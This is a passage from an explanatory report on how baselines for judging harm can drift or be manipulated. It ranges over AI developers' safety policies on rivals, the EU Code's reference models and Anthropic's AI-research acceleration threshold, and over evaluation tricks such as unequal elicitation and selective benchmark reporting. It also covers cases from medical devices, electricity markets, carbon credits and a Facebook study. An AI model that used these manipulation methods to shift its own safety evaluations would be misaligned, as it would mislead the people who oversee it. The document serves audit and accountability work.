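Williams and colleagues see two dangers even if companies make all these judgments perfectly. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company lowers the baseline and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the "boiling frog" case, many small increases accumulate unnoticed, as in the example of ten releases. A race is visible, so the public or a regulator may respond, but slow drift can continue for longer because each decision looks reasonable by itself.

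They doubt that an aviation regulator would let an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Removing safeguards for this reason could also increase a company's legal liability, because a company that has already installed a safeguard against a danger can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework included conditions intended to prevent a race. Before adjusting its safeguards, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable protection. It also had to conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It had to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

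A requirement to stay more protective than the worst rival is a weak limit. If OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60%, OpenAI could fall to 61% and still meet it. If every developer followed the same rule, none could drop below the existing minimum, but a company that didn't follow it could lower that minimum for everyone. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition on overall risk, which has no numerical threshold. Announcing the change publicly also helps, because outsiders can at least see that the baseline has moved.

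Other companies used rivals and existing tools in different ways, according to the policies that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Company and date of policy | What it compared a model with | What the comparison could affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A highly capable model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it required |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | How strongly it protected a model's weights |
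| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reached the "critical" level |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open models | Its overall assessment of the risk |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and tools such as internet search | Whether a model crossed a danger threshold |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that warning in September but kept the argument that some protections have little social value unless the whole industry uses them.

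Meta's test has the same flaw as the but-for test in the case of the two fires. It counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. If two models could each supply the missing help, removing either one would leave the catastrophe possible, so neither would count as critical. A second dangerous model would then make the first look safer. Meta did not explain how it would apply the test, so it may have intended a more sensible reading.

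The developers' best reply is that a company can't make the world safe by acting alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is persuasive for harms that any sufficiently capable model could cause, but much less so for bad medical advice, because a company's safeguards protect its own users whatever its rivals do.

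### Anthropic's policy from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its approach to rivals more than once. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

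Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a broader exception that had appeared in October 2024. If another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced this arrangement. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not. The exception is therefore now part of the policy's basic structure. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

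Version 3.4 uses several baselines for different purposes. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-funded team with the model could do work that would otherwise require one of a few leading specialists. The example baseline for this threshold is the best models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, a 2026 model does not look less important just because a 2025 model could already help.

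The policy also requires regular Risk Reports that analyse the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own share is small. The August 2026 report covers both the absolute risk and Anthropic's share of it, as thezvi noted approvingly in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Additional duties apply if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high but relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then describe:

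- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing stronger ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, then in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust's members hold no shares and choose most of the board.

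These duties make a comparison with rivals harder to hide and slower to approve. They do not limit the total risk, so the board and the trust could approve ten successive increases of 5%. The policy defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. The result depends heavily on how that word is read, because each developer can regard the others' models as unavoidable.

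Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it must match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay its own models if necessary. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case. Anthropic makes a weaker commitment for when one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It promises to make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily to delay its models.

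### Double the rate of progress

Anthropic also needs a baseline for the speed of AI development. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, their abilities might advance faster than anyone can make them safe. One of the policy's thresholds is therefore a doubling of the rate of progress, where automated research plausibly caused much of the increase.

Version 3.0 described this as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take that to mean twice as much progress or twice as much work per researcher, so Anthropic specified in April 2026 that it meant progress. Doubling research effort does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

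Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a combined improvement of 9 times. Because yearly improvements multiply, two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an improvement of 81 times in one year, not 18.

In version 3.4, the new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help for at least three generations of models. The July revision also settled that AI does not meet the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress has been running at 10 units a year and would now fall to 4 without AI, because the easy improvements are gone, but AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but the threshold is not met because the actual rate hasn't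 changed.

That choice makes sense for a warning about runaway acceleration, because a steady trend may simply continue. It would be a poor way to measure how much AI contributes to research. That measurement should compare 10 with 4.

Including a recent speed-up in the baseline can also change the result. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration of 2025. If so, and if the faster pace lasted long enough, it could count as the fastest rate without AI. Suppose that progress ran at 10 units a year until 2024, 14 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The 2026 rate is 2.4 times the rate before 2025 but only 1.7 times the 2025 rate.

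The estimates came very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version. Reducing the estimated baseline rate by 2% would raise the factor to 2.01. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

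On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing with American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration.

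AP (2026) reported on November 5 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This comparison resembles the test in the policy but uses a different baseline, since AI may already have been helping a year earlier. Outsiders can't properly check the company's own baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

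### Safe reference models in the EU Code

Company policies leave the choice of reference model largely to the company. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets conditions for that choice. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Appendix 2, a developer may treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if all of these conditions hold:

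- The model was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment and found the risk acceptable.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risk unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different route to the harm and the model scores no higher, or only negligibly higher, than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk. The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code normally requires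 for that risk.

Requiring the reference model to have had a full assessment should prevent most chains of comparisons. Suppose that model A has passed a full assessment and model B gets lighter treatment because it resembles A. Model C can't use B as a reference, because B hasn't had a full assessment, so it must be compared with A instead. If the permitted margin were as large as 5%, a model compared directly with A could be at most 5% riskier than A, but a chain of ten comparisons could end with a model 63% riskier. If A turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or carry out the parts of B's assessment that it skipped.

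The Code still has two weaknesses. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could gradually relax them while putting each new model through a full assessment. Models are also compared one at a time. If ten models are each as safe as A and each have as many users, together they may injure ten times as many people as A did.

Exempting models already on the market weakens the first condition, because a model that nobody has fully assessed can become the standard for others. The exemption spared companies from reassessing every old product, and the other two conditions still apply to those products. It also does little for the most capable models of December 2026, which score far above anything available in July 2025. It matters more for smaller, cheaper models that have only now reached mid-2025 levels. A developer could compare one of these with an old model whose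 risk seemed tolerable mainly because few people had yet learned to misuse it.

The second condition rules out most closed models from rivals, since outsiders rarely know enough about them. The Code does permit a comparison with rivals' open models when the safeguards in question protect model weights from theft. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether a developer may also use rivals' models to justify weaker safeguards against other harms.

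### Why the railway rule does not cause drift

Under GAMAB, the European transport principle, a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art, so the standard cannot fall. If each of ten new systems has 5% less risk than the one before, the tenth has about 40% less risk than the original. An AI developer that compares itself with its least careful rival also uses an existing system as the baseline, but chooses one from the bottom of the market instead of the top.

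GAMAB applies to the system as a whole, so it would permit a new train control system that caused one more injury a year at level crossings if it prevented three in collisions. This allows useful changes, but it can also leave one group worse off, as with the pedestrians injured by the driving system.

European railway law also guards against outdated comparisons. Under a 2013 regulation, an engineer may use an existing system as the reference only if it has similar functions and operating conditions, experience has shown that its level of safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today. This excludes systems that regulators tolerate only because they are old. The EU's AI Code has no equally strict test for models from before July 2025, although its third condition partly overlaps with the railway rule.

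German engineers have used another approach that starts from a total. They take the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and require that a new technical system add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. The fraction is small because each person encounters many technical systems. A regulator could similarly divide a limit on AI risk among developers, so that ten companies could not each claim a small increase. The regulator would first need to estimate the risk from each model, which would be hard because AI has nothing like the railways' long record of accidents.

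### Medical devices cleared because they resemble old ones

American rules for medical devices allow both chains of comparisons and starting points that were never assessed. Under a 1976 law, manufacturers can sell many kinds of device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as a predicate. The first predicates were on sale before the law took effect, and most had never been systematically reviewed for safety and effectiveness. A device that the FDA clears in this way can then serve as a predicate for the next one.

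The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, reached the American market by this route without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the comparisons behind its clearance back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Each one covered only a limited set of differences, and no step required a test of how the final combination would perform in patients.

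The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace its 510(k) process for clearing medical devices. It concluded that a new device could not be shown to be safe by showing that it was equivalent to an unassessed one. It did not conclude that the devices already on the market were generally dangerous, and most of them have never had a serious recall. The process also lets manufacturers make small improvements without the cost of a new trial, which can benefit patients.

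A faulty predicate seems to be a warning sign. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in 2023 that devices whose predicates had had the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. Inherited defects could explain this, but so could the type of device, since heart pumps are riskier than thermometers and usually have other heart pumps as predicates. In draft guidance that year, the FDA advised manufacturers to prefer predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems.

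Most AI-based medical devices in the United States have also entered the market through this process. In 2023, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues found that more than a third of those cleared had originated from devices without AI. A program that reads X-rays can have the same purpose as an older image viewer and still fail in ways the viewer could not, such as missing tumours in a group of patients who were rare in its training data. The Code's condition about materially different routes to harm would rule out that comparison, provided the developer foresaw the difference.

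## Finding out whether a baseline has been manipulated

A baseline can be wrong because a chain of comparisons ended in a bad standard without anyone cheating, or because somebody profits from the error. In both cases the measured harm is wrong, and people applying an outcomes-only rule can correct it without considering motives. Motive still matters to an auditor, because someone who gains from a false baseline has reason to produce another.

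### Telling a mistake from a strategy

Random errors should fall on both sides of the truth. If a company estimates 20 baselines and 18 err in its favour, chance is an unlikely explanation. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least 18 would favour the company only about once in 5,000 times. But a flawed method applied to all 20 can bias them in the same direction without anyone intending it. Conduct that makes sense only as a way of moving the baseline is better evidence of manipulation.

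| Method | Who gains | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the most flattering comparison after seeing the results | Whoever chooses the comparison | Earlier drafts with a different baseline, or a late change without a good reason |
| Making the alternative worse | The seller of the new product | An alternative that does worse in the test than in ordinary use |
| Inflating the reference period | Anyone who earns money for improving on it | A jump that starts and stops with the measurement |
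| Testing the two sides with unequal effort | A seller who wants a large gap, or a developer who wants a small one | Different numbers of attempts, tools or working hours |
| Withholding data | Whoever holds the records | Missing dates, or results that outsiders can't reproduce |

Claimants can manipulate a baseline too. If their expert tries ten comparison groups and reports only the one with the fewest expected injuries, that is as selective as a company reporting only the one with the most.

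Drug trials show how a weak alternative can make a new product look better. In 2000, John Geddes and colleagues reviewed 52 trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with older ones. The newer drugs' advantage in effectiveness and overall tolerability disappeared in trials where patients took no more than 12 milligrams a day of haloperidol, or an equivalent dose of another older drug, though the newer drugs still caused fewer movement problems. High doses were common at the time, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone chose them to favour the new drugs. An alternative can also get worse without anyone planning it, as the Polish doctors' unaided performance may have after AI was introduced.

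### A paper mill that earned money for doing nothing

The clearest case of an inflated reference period comes from electricity. Grid operators pay large customers to use less power when demand is high. They can meter what a factory uses, but they have to estimate what it would otherwise have used:

payment = (baseline use − actual use) × price

A factory can therefore earn money by cutting its use or by raising its baseline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale power markets, penalised several participants in a New England program for raising theirs. One case concerned a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, which used about 95 megawatts (MW) and normally generated most of this itself. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes a plan that the consultant Richard Silkman devised for the mill:

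1. The grid operator based a new participant's baseline on its grid purchases over five business days. On those days in July 2007, the mill turned its generator down by 30–40 MW between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m.
2. It bought the missing power from the grid, which raised its purchases to 30–45 MW in those hours, compared with 5–10 MW in the evening.
3. The mill then ran its generator normally again. Almost every weekday it offered to cut its use, nearly always at the lowest price the program allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour, and the operator nearly always accepted.
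4. The operator left out any day with an accepted offer when it updated the baseline, so the inflated figure barely changed for six months.

In rounded figures, the mill normally bought 8 MW, so with a baseline of 38 MW it appeared to save 30 MW for 11 hours a day, or 330 megawatt-hours. At $100 per megawatt-hour, that would earn it $33,000 a day. With the true baseline of 8 MW, it would earn nothing. The operator actually paid $36,193 for the first day and $3.34 million in total, at the expense of New England's electricity customers.

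The mill spent about $120,000 on the extra grid power and expected to earn it back within a week. It had no other business reason to buy power that it could make more cheaply, and to do so only during the program's hours.

Silkman replied that the mill's purchases varied too much for anyone to define a normal level, and that no rule prohibited turning the generator down. He also pointed out that the operator had the meter readings and, after a breakdown in November, had told the mill to restore its July baseline. FERC found that the operator didn't know how the mill had reached that baseline. Normal variation doesn't explain why the mill's purchases rose during the same 11 hours on five business days in a row, though it does make an exact baseline hard to set.

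In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill admitted the facts without admitting fraud. It agreed to return its $2.84 million share and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the mill was in bankruptcy, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, which left a penalty of only $200,000. If a firm loses its gain and pays a penalty only when a regulator catches it, cheating stops being profitable when

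chance of getting caught > gain / (gain + penalty)

With the full $10 million penalty, the chance would have to exceed 22%. With $200,000, it would have to exceed 93%.

FERC also imposed penalties of $5 million on a second mill, Lincoln Paper, $7.5 million on Silkman's firm and $1.25 million on Silkman personally (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013)). Silkman and his firm settled in 2020 for $1.475 million, payable over seven years (Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020)).

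### The ratchet effect

The rule that froze the mill's baseline also protected honest participants. If each day's purchases had counted for a tenth of the next day's baseline, the mill's false saving of 30 MW would have shrunk to about 10 MW after ten working days. But a factory that really cut its use by 30 MW every day would have lost its payments just as fast.

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. When this year's result sets next year's target, anyone who improves faces a harder target. Soviet factory managers were known for holding back output because a good year would bring a higher quota.

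The same thing could happen with the AI advice line. Suppose the health service pays the system's supplier $10,000 for each serious injury below a target, starting from 50 injuries a year. The supplier can reduce injuries to 30 a year immediately, or by five each year for four years.

| Supplier's choice | Injuries over four years | Payment if last year's result is the target | Payment if the target stays at 50 |
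|---|---|---|---|
| Improve immediately | 120 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Improve by five a year | 150 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

With the moving target, the supplier earns the same whether it reduces injuries quickly or slowly, so it has no reason to hurry. But the slower reduction leaves 30 more people seriously injured. If there is no charge for missing the target, the supplier could also let injuries return to 50 in the fifth year and then be paid again for reducing them.

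A rule that each new AI model must be at least as safe as the last prevents baseline drift, but it also gives developers a reason to withhold their best safeguards, because they would have to match that level of safety in every later model. A regulator could fix the target for several years, or base it on other companies' results so that a company's own progress doesn't raise its target. Using other companies' results works less well when there are only a few companies, because they could all hold back together.

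### Forest carbon credits

Forest projects sell carbon credits, each supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. A project earns credits for the difference between the deforestation forecast without it and the deforestation that actually occurs, so a higher forecast gives it more credits to sell.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared the deforestation forecasts at 26 projects in six countries with synthetic controls. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unprotected areas that together resemble the project area, including in how fast it lost forest before the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. According to the forestry research centre CIFOR, only 5.4 million (6.1%) of the 89 million credits that projects in the study expected to generate were likely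 to represent additional emissions reductions.

The certifier Verra's rebuttal, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), calls the study's conclusions unreliable, partly because the study covered a minority of the 93 registered projects and, by Verra's count, omitted two of its own 26.

Later work with larger samples and different methods also found exaggerated claims. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. They estimated that 36 of the projects slowed deforestation, but that the projects together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, put the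 ratio at 3.9 for 23 projects, which claimed to have saved about 123,000 hectares of forest, compared with an estimated 32,000. Two of those projects accounted for almost half of the claimed area.

Defenders of the projects offered two other explanations for the gap. One was that the global satellite maps used in the independent studies miss forest loss that the projects' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues checked this inside 36 projects and found a higher median loss on the independent map (0.26% a year) than on the projects' maps (0.17%).

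The other explanation was that outsiders overlook local threats, such as land disputes, that led people to set up projects where they did. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to justify the projects' claims. Without one, their estimates already equalled or exceeded the claims of five of the 23 projects. A factor as influential as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest one they measured, would justify the claims of five more, and one twice as influential would bring the total to 15. They consider a factor that strong implausible, but the evidence of exaggeration across the whole group is still firmer than the evidence against most individual projects.

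Much of the bias came from the reference areas that projects used for their forecasts. One project area in Peru was on average 25.5 hours' travel away and 95% forested at the start, while its reference area was 13.8 hours away and 78% forested. Loggers and farmers can reach the reference area more easily, so its losses are a poor guide to what would have happened in the project area without the project.

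Developers could also choose among several approved methods for setting a baseline, Thales West told Mongabay in *Carbon credit certifier Verra updates accounting method amid growing criticism* (2023). Choosing the highest figure inflates the baseline even if every method is right on average. If five methods have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 hectares, and a project reduces deforestation from 100 hectares to 90, the highest of the five baselines will average about 123 hectares. The developer will then claim to have saved about 33 hectares instead of 10.

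*Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) argues that this flexibility left ample room for manipulation. It also cites a check of nine projects' forecasting models against past deforestation. The best model scored 11.7%, where 100% is a perfect match, and three scored below 1%. A developer who saw such a score had good reason to doubt the forecast.

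None of this shows which developers meant to exaggerate. A forecast that is too high by accident makes a project look more profitable, so developers are more likely to go ahead with it. Inflated baselines would therefore be overrepresented in the market even if every forecaster were honest.

### The Facebook feed experiment

A technology company can alter a comparison more directly than a forest developer can, because it often runs both of the systems being compared. In 2020, Meta let academic researchers experiment on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a random group of consenting users got a feed with the newest posts first, from September 24 to December 23. The control group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses what each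 user sees. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the control group's feed than in the newest-first feed.

But the usual algorithm changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the US election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated from a separate set of Facebook data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

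On a scale where the newest-first feed scores 100 for untrustworthy content, the algorithm scored 59. If the changes cut its score by 24% for the last 51 of the 91 days, it would have scored roughly 68 without them.

| Assumption about the emergency changes | Algorithm's reduction in untrustworthy content |
|---|---|
| They had no effect | 41% |
| They worked from November 3 | 32% |
| They worked throughout the experiment | 22% |

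The calculation assumes that the changes did not affect the newest-first feed. It also combines two measures of untrustworthiness. Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with repeated reports against them, and Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. A surge of false election stories could also have hidden part of the changes' effect. On each of these assumptions, the algorithm still does better than the newest-first feed, but by much less than the published figure.

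The original authors replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They stood by their conclusions and noted that their paper had said a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports that Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

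The reply is correct about what the experiment measured, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what Facebook's feed does in an ordinary month. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election was reason enough to make them. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company that knew researchers were studying it could make such changes to influence the results, and outsiders could not easily tell. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes.

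Meta may also have influenced which results appeared first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first.

The altered control group affects newer research too. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the same project. For three months around the election, Meta filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users, removing posts by sources that repeatedly published falsehoods. The researchers found no measurable change in beliefs or attitudes.

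In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes that the control group's feed already had fewer falsehoods than usual, and that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The experiment therefore tested a little extra moderation and can't show what would happen if Meta stopped moderating falsehoods altogether.

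### Unequal effort in testing AI models

Testers can lower a baseline without changing the comparison model by working less hard to bring out its full ability. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and allowing more attempts. In the invented example below, thorough testing raises the new model's score from 45% to 60% and the older model's from 35% to 50%.

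| Testing of new model | Testing of older model | New model's score | Older model's score | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Thorough | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Thorough | Basic | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Basic | Thorough | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| Basic | Basic | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

A marketing department would prefer the gap of 25 points, and a developer that has to show its new model adds little danger would prefer the gap of −5.

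In February 2025, the AI company xAI published a comparison of the first kind, a chart showing its Grok 3 models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics test. The chart included a score for Grok based on the most common answer in 64 attempts, but left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's model. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, its most common answer in 64 attempts will be right more than 90% of the time. On first attempts alone, OpenAI's model did better than Grok. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

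Test results also depend on the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that changing only this software altered results on a well-known coding test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Differences of that size can reverse the ranking of two models with similar abilities.

Companies can also test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed the study's criticisms and said they invited all developers to submit more models. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will be about two standard errors above their true level through luck alone. Collecting new votes on the chosen variant would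 remove this effect, but a company that tried 27 variants would still have had more chances to find a good one than a company that tried two.

### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can require both sides to write down the comparison group, the period and the formula before anyone sees the results. This stops them from choosing a flattering baseline afterwards, but anyone could still change the thing being measured. Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its feed. Advance notice can even help someone cheat, as when the paper mill knew exactly which five days to inflate. An operator could avoid this by choosing reference days at random from the months before a firm applied.

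A placebo period is a time when there should be no effect to find. If the usual calculation finds one anyway, something is wrong with the baseline. The mill's July baseline, applied to a normal week before the mill joined the program, would have shown a saving of about 30 MW when there was none. The test can't detect a change that begins at the same time as the real measurement, as a company's temporary improvement to its product might.

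Using several control groups shows how much an estimate depends on which group is chosen. An estimate that an AI system prevented 8, 10 or 11 injuries, depending on the group, is more believable than one that ranges from 2 to 25. But the estimates can also agree because the groups share a bias. If rent software raises prices in every nearby town, comparing with five of those towns is no better than comparing with one. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues' method shows how strong a shared hidden factor would have to be to change the verdict, but not whether such a factor exists.

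For AI tests, the auditor should compare the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the staff hours used on each model. Equal effort doesn't guarantee a fair result, because a prompt may suit one model better than another, and developers know their own models best. Independent specialists could tune each model separately within the same budget. If both models are tested equally carelessly, the gap between the models' scores may be right while both scores are too low, which matters when a safety rule depends on the new model's own score.

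Having an outside body hold the raw data prevents a company from deleting or editing unfavourable records. This would not have exposed the paper mill by itself, because the grid operator already had accurate readings of the purchases the mill had made to mislead the operator. Outside custody also helps little if the company controls how the data are produced. The lead academics in the Meta project took no money from the company and had the final say over their text, but every measurement came from Meta's own systems. Rizoiu recalls that the project's independent evaluator called this "independence by permission".

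Finally, the auditor can ask for the result under every defensible baseline, as in the table for the Facebook feed. A party that had picked the most favorable figure would then have to publish the others beside it. The results will still leave out any baseline that nobody thought of, and someone who dislikes a clear result can add implausible baselines to make it look uncertain. Each baseline therefore needs a stated reason for including it and the name of whoever proposed it.

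## Matching the baseline to the decision, with a worked case

Even a baseline that nobody has tampered with can be wrong for the decision at hand. The right baseline depends on whether the aim is to compensate a victim, make firms more careful, decide whether to deploy a system, or limit the total danger to the public.

### Compensating an injured person

The usual rule for compensation is that damages should put the injured party "in the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong, as the House of Lords stated in *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* (1880).

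That position can be hard to imagine. 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Holds That Damages for Lost Years Can Be Awarded* (2026) describes a girl who suffered a severe brain injury at birth through admitted negligence and has a life expectancy of 29. Both sides agreed that she would otherwise have gained qualifications, worked until 68 and drawn a pension. The UK Supreme Court held that children like her can claim for the years of life they have lost, so a court has to put a value on the career she would have had.

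New Law Journal's *‘Lost years’ precedent overturned* (2026) reports that one judge, Lady Rose, dissented, warning that courts may award more when a child's family is successful but use average earnings when it is not. Suppose family evidence points to earnings of £50,000 a year for half of children and £30,000 for the rest, so the average is £40,000. If courts use the higher of the family-based figure and the average for each child, they will assume earnings of £45,000 on average, an eighth too much.

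A more serious objection is that this baseline preserves existing injustice. *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019) cites an analysis of earnings tables that distinguish by race and gender. For the same injury and education, a 20-year-old black woman would receive $1.24 million in lost wages and a white man $2.28 million. Defenders say that the tables only describe inequality and that damages should be accurate. Critics reply that the tables are discriminatory and ignore possible progress during the victim's life.

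California's *Senate Bill No. 41* provides that damages for lost wages "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". The ban may make awards less accurate as forecasts, but it removes a bad incentive. Under the race- and gender-based tables, a company whose AI system injured young black women would pay about half as much for lost wages as one whose system injured young white men.

### Making firms more careful

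For deterrence, the relevant figure is the harm that the firm could have prevented at a reasonable cost. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates how liability affects a firm's choice of care with an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The probability of an accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes faces the same totals and chooses moderate care.

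Now suppose that the firm pays only for harm H above a baseline b:

payment = max(0, H − b)

If the firm serves enough people for actual harm to stay close to the expected figure, its costs are as follows.

| Baseline b | Cost with no care | Cost with moderate care | Cost with high care | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 13 | 14 | Moderate |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 | Moderate |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | Moderate |
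| 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | None or moderate |
| 15 | 0 | 3 | 6 | None |

A baseline of 8 reduces what the firm pays without changing its choice, because each unit of harm above 8 still costs it one unit. With a baseline above 12, the firm does better by taking no care. Even a baseline of 10 can discourage new precautions. Suppose a new precaution costs 1 and reduces harm from 10 to 7. A firm that pays for all harm will adopt it, but a firm with a baseline of 10 would save nothing by doing so.

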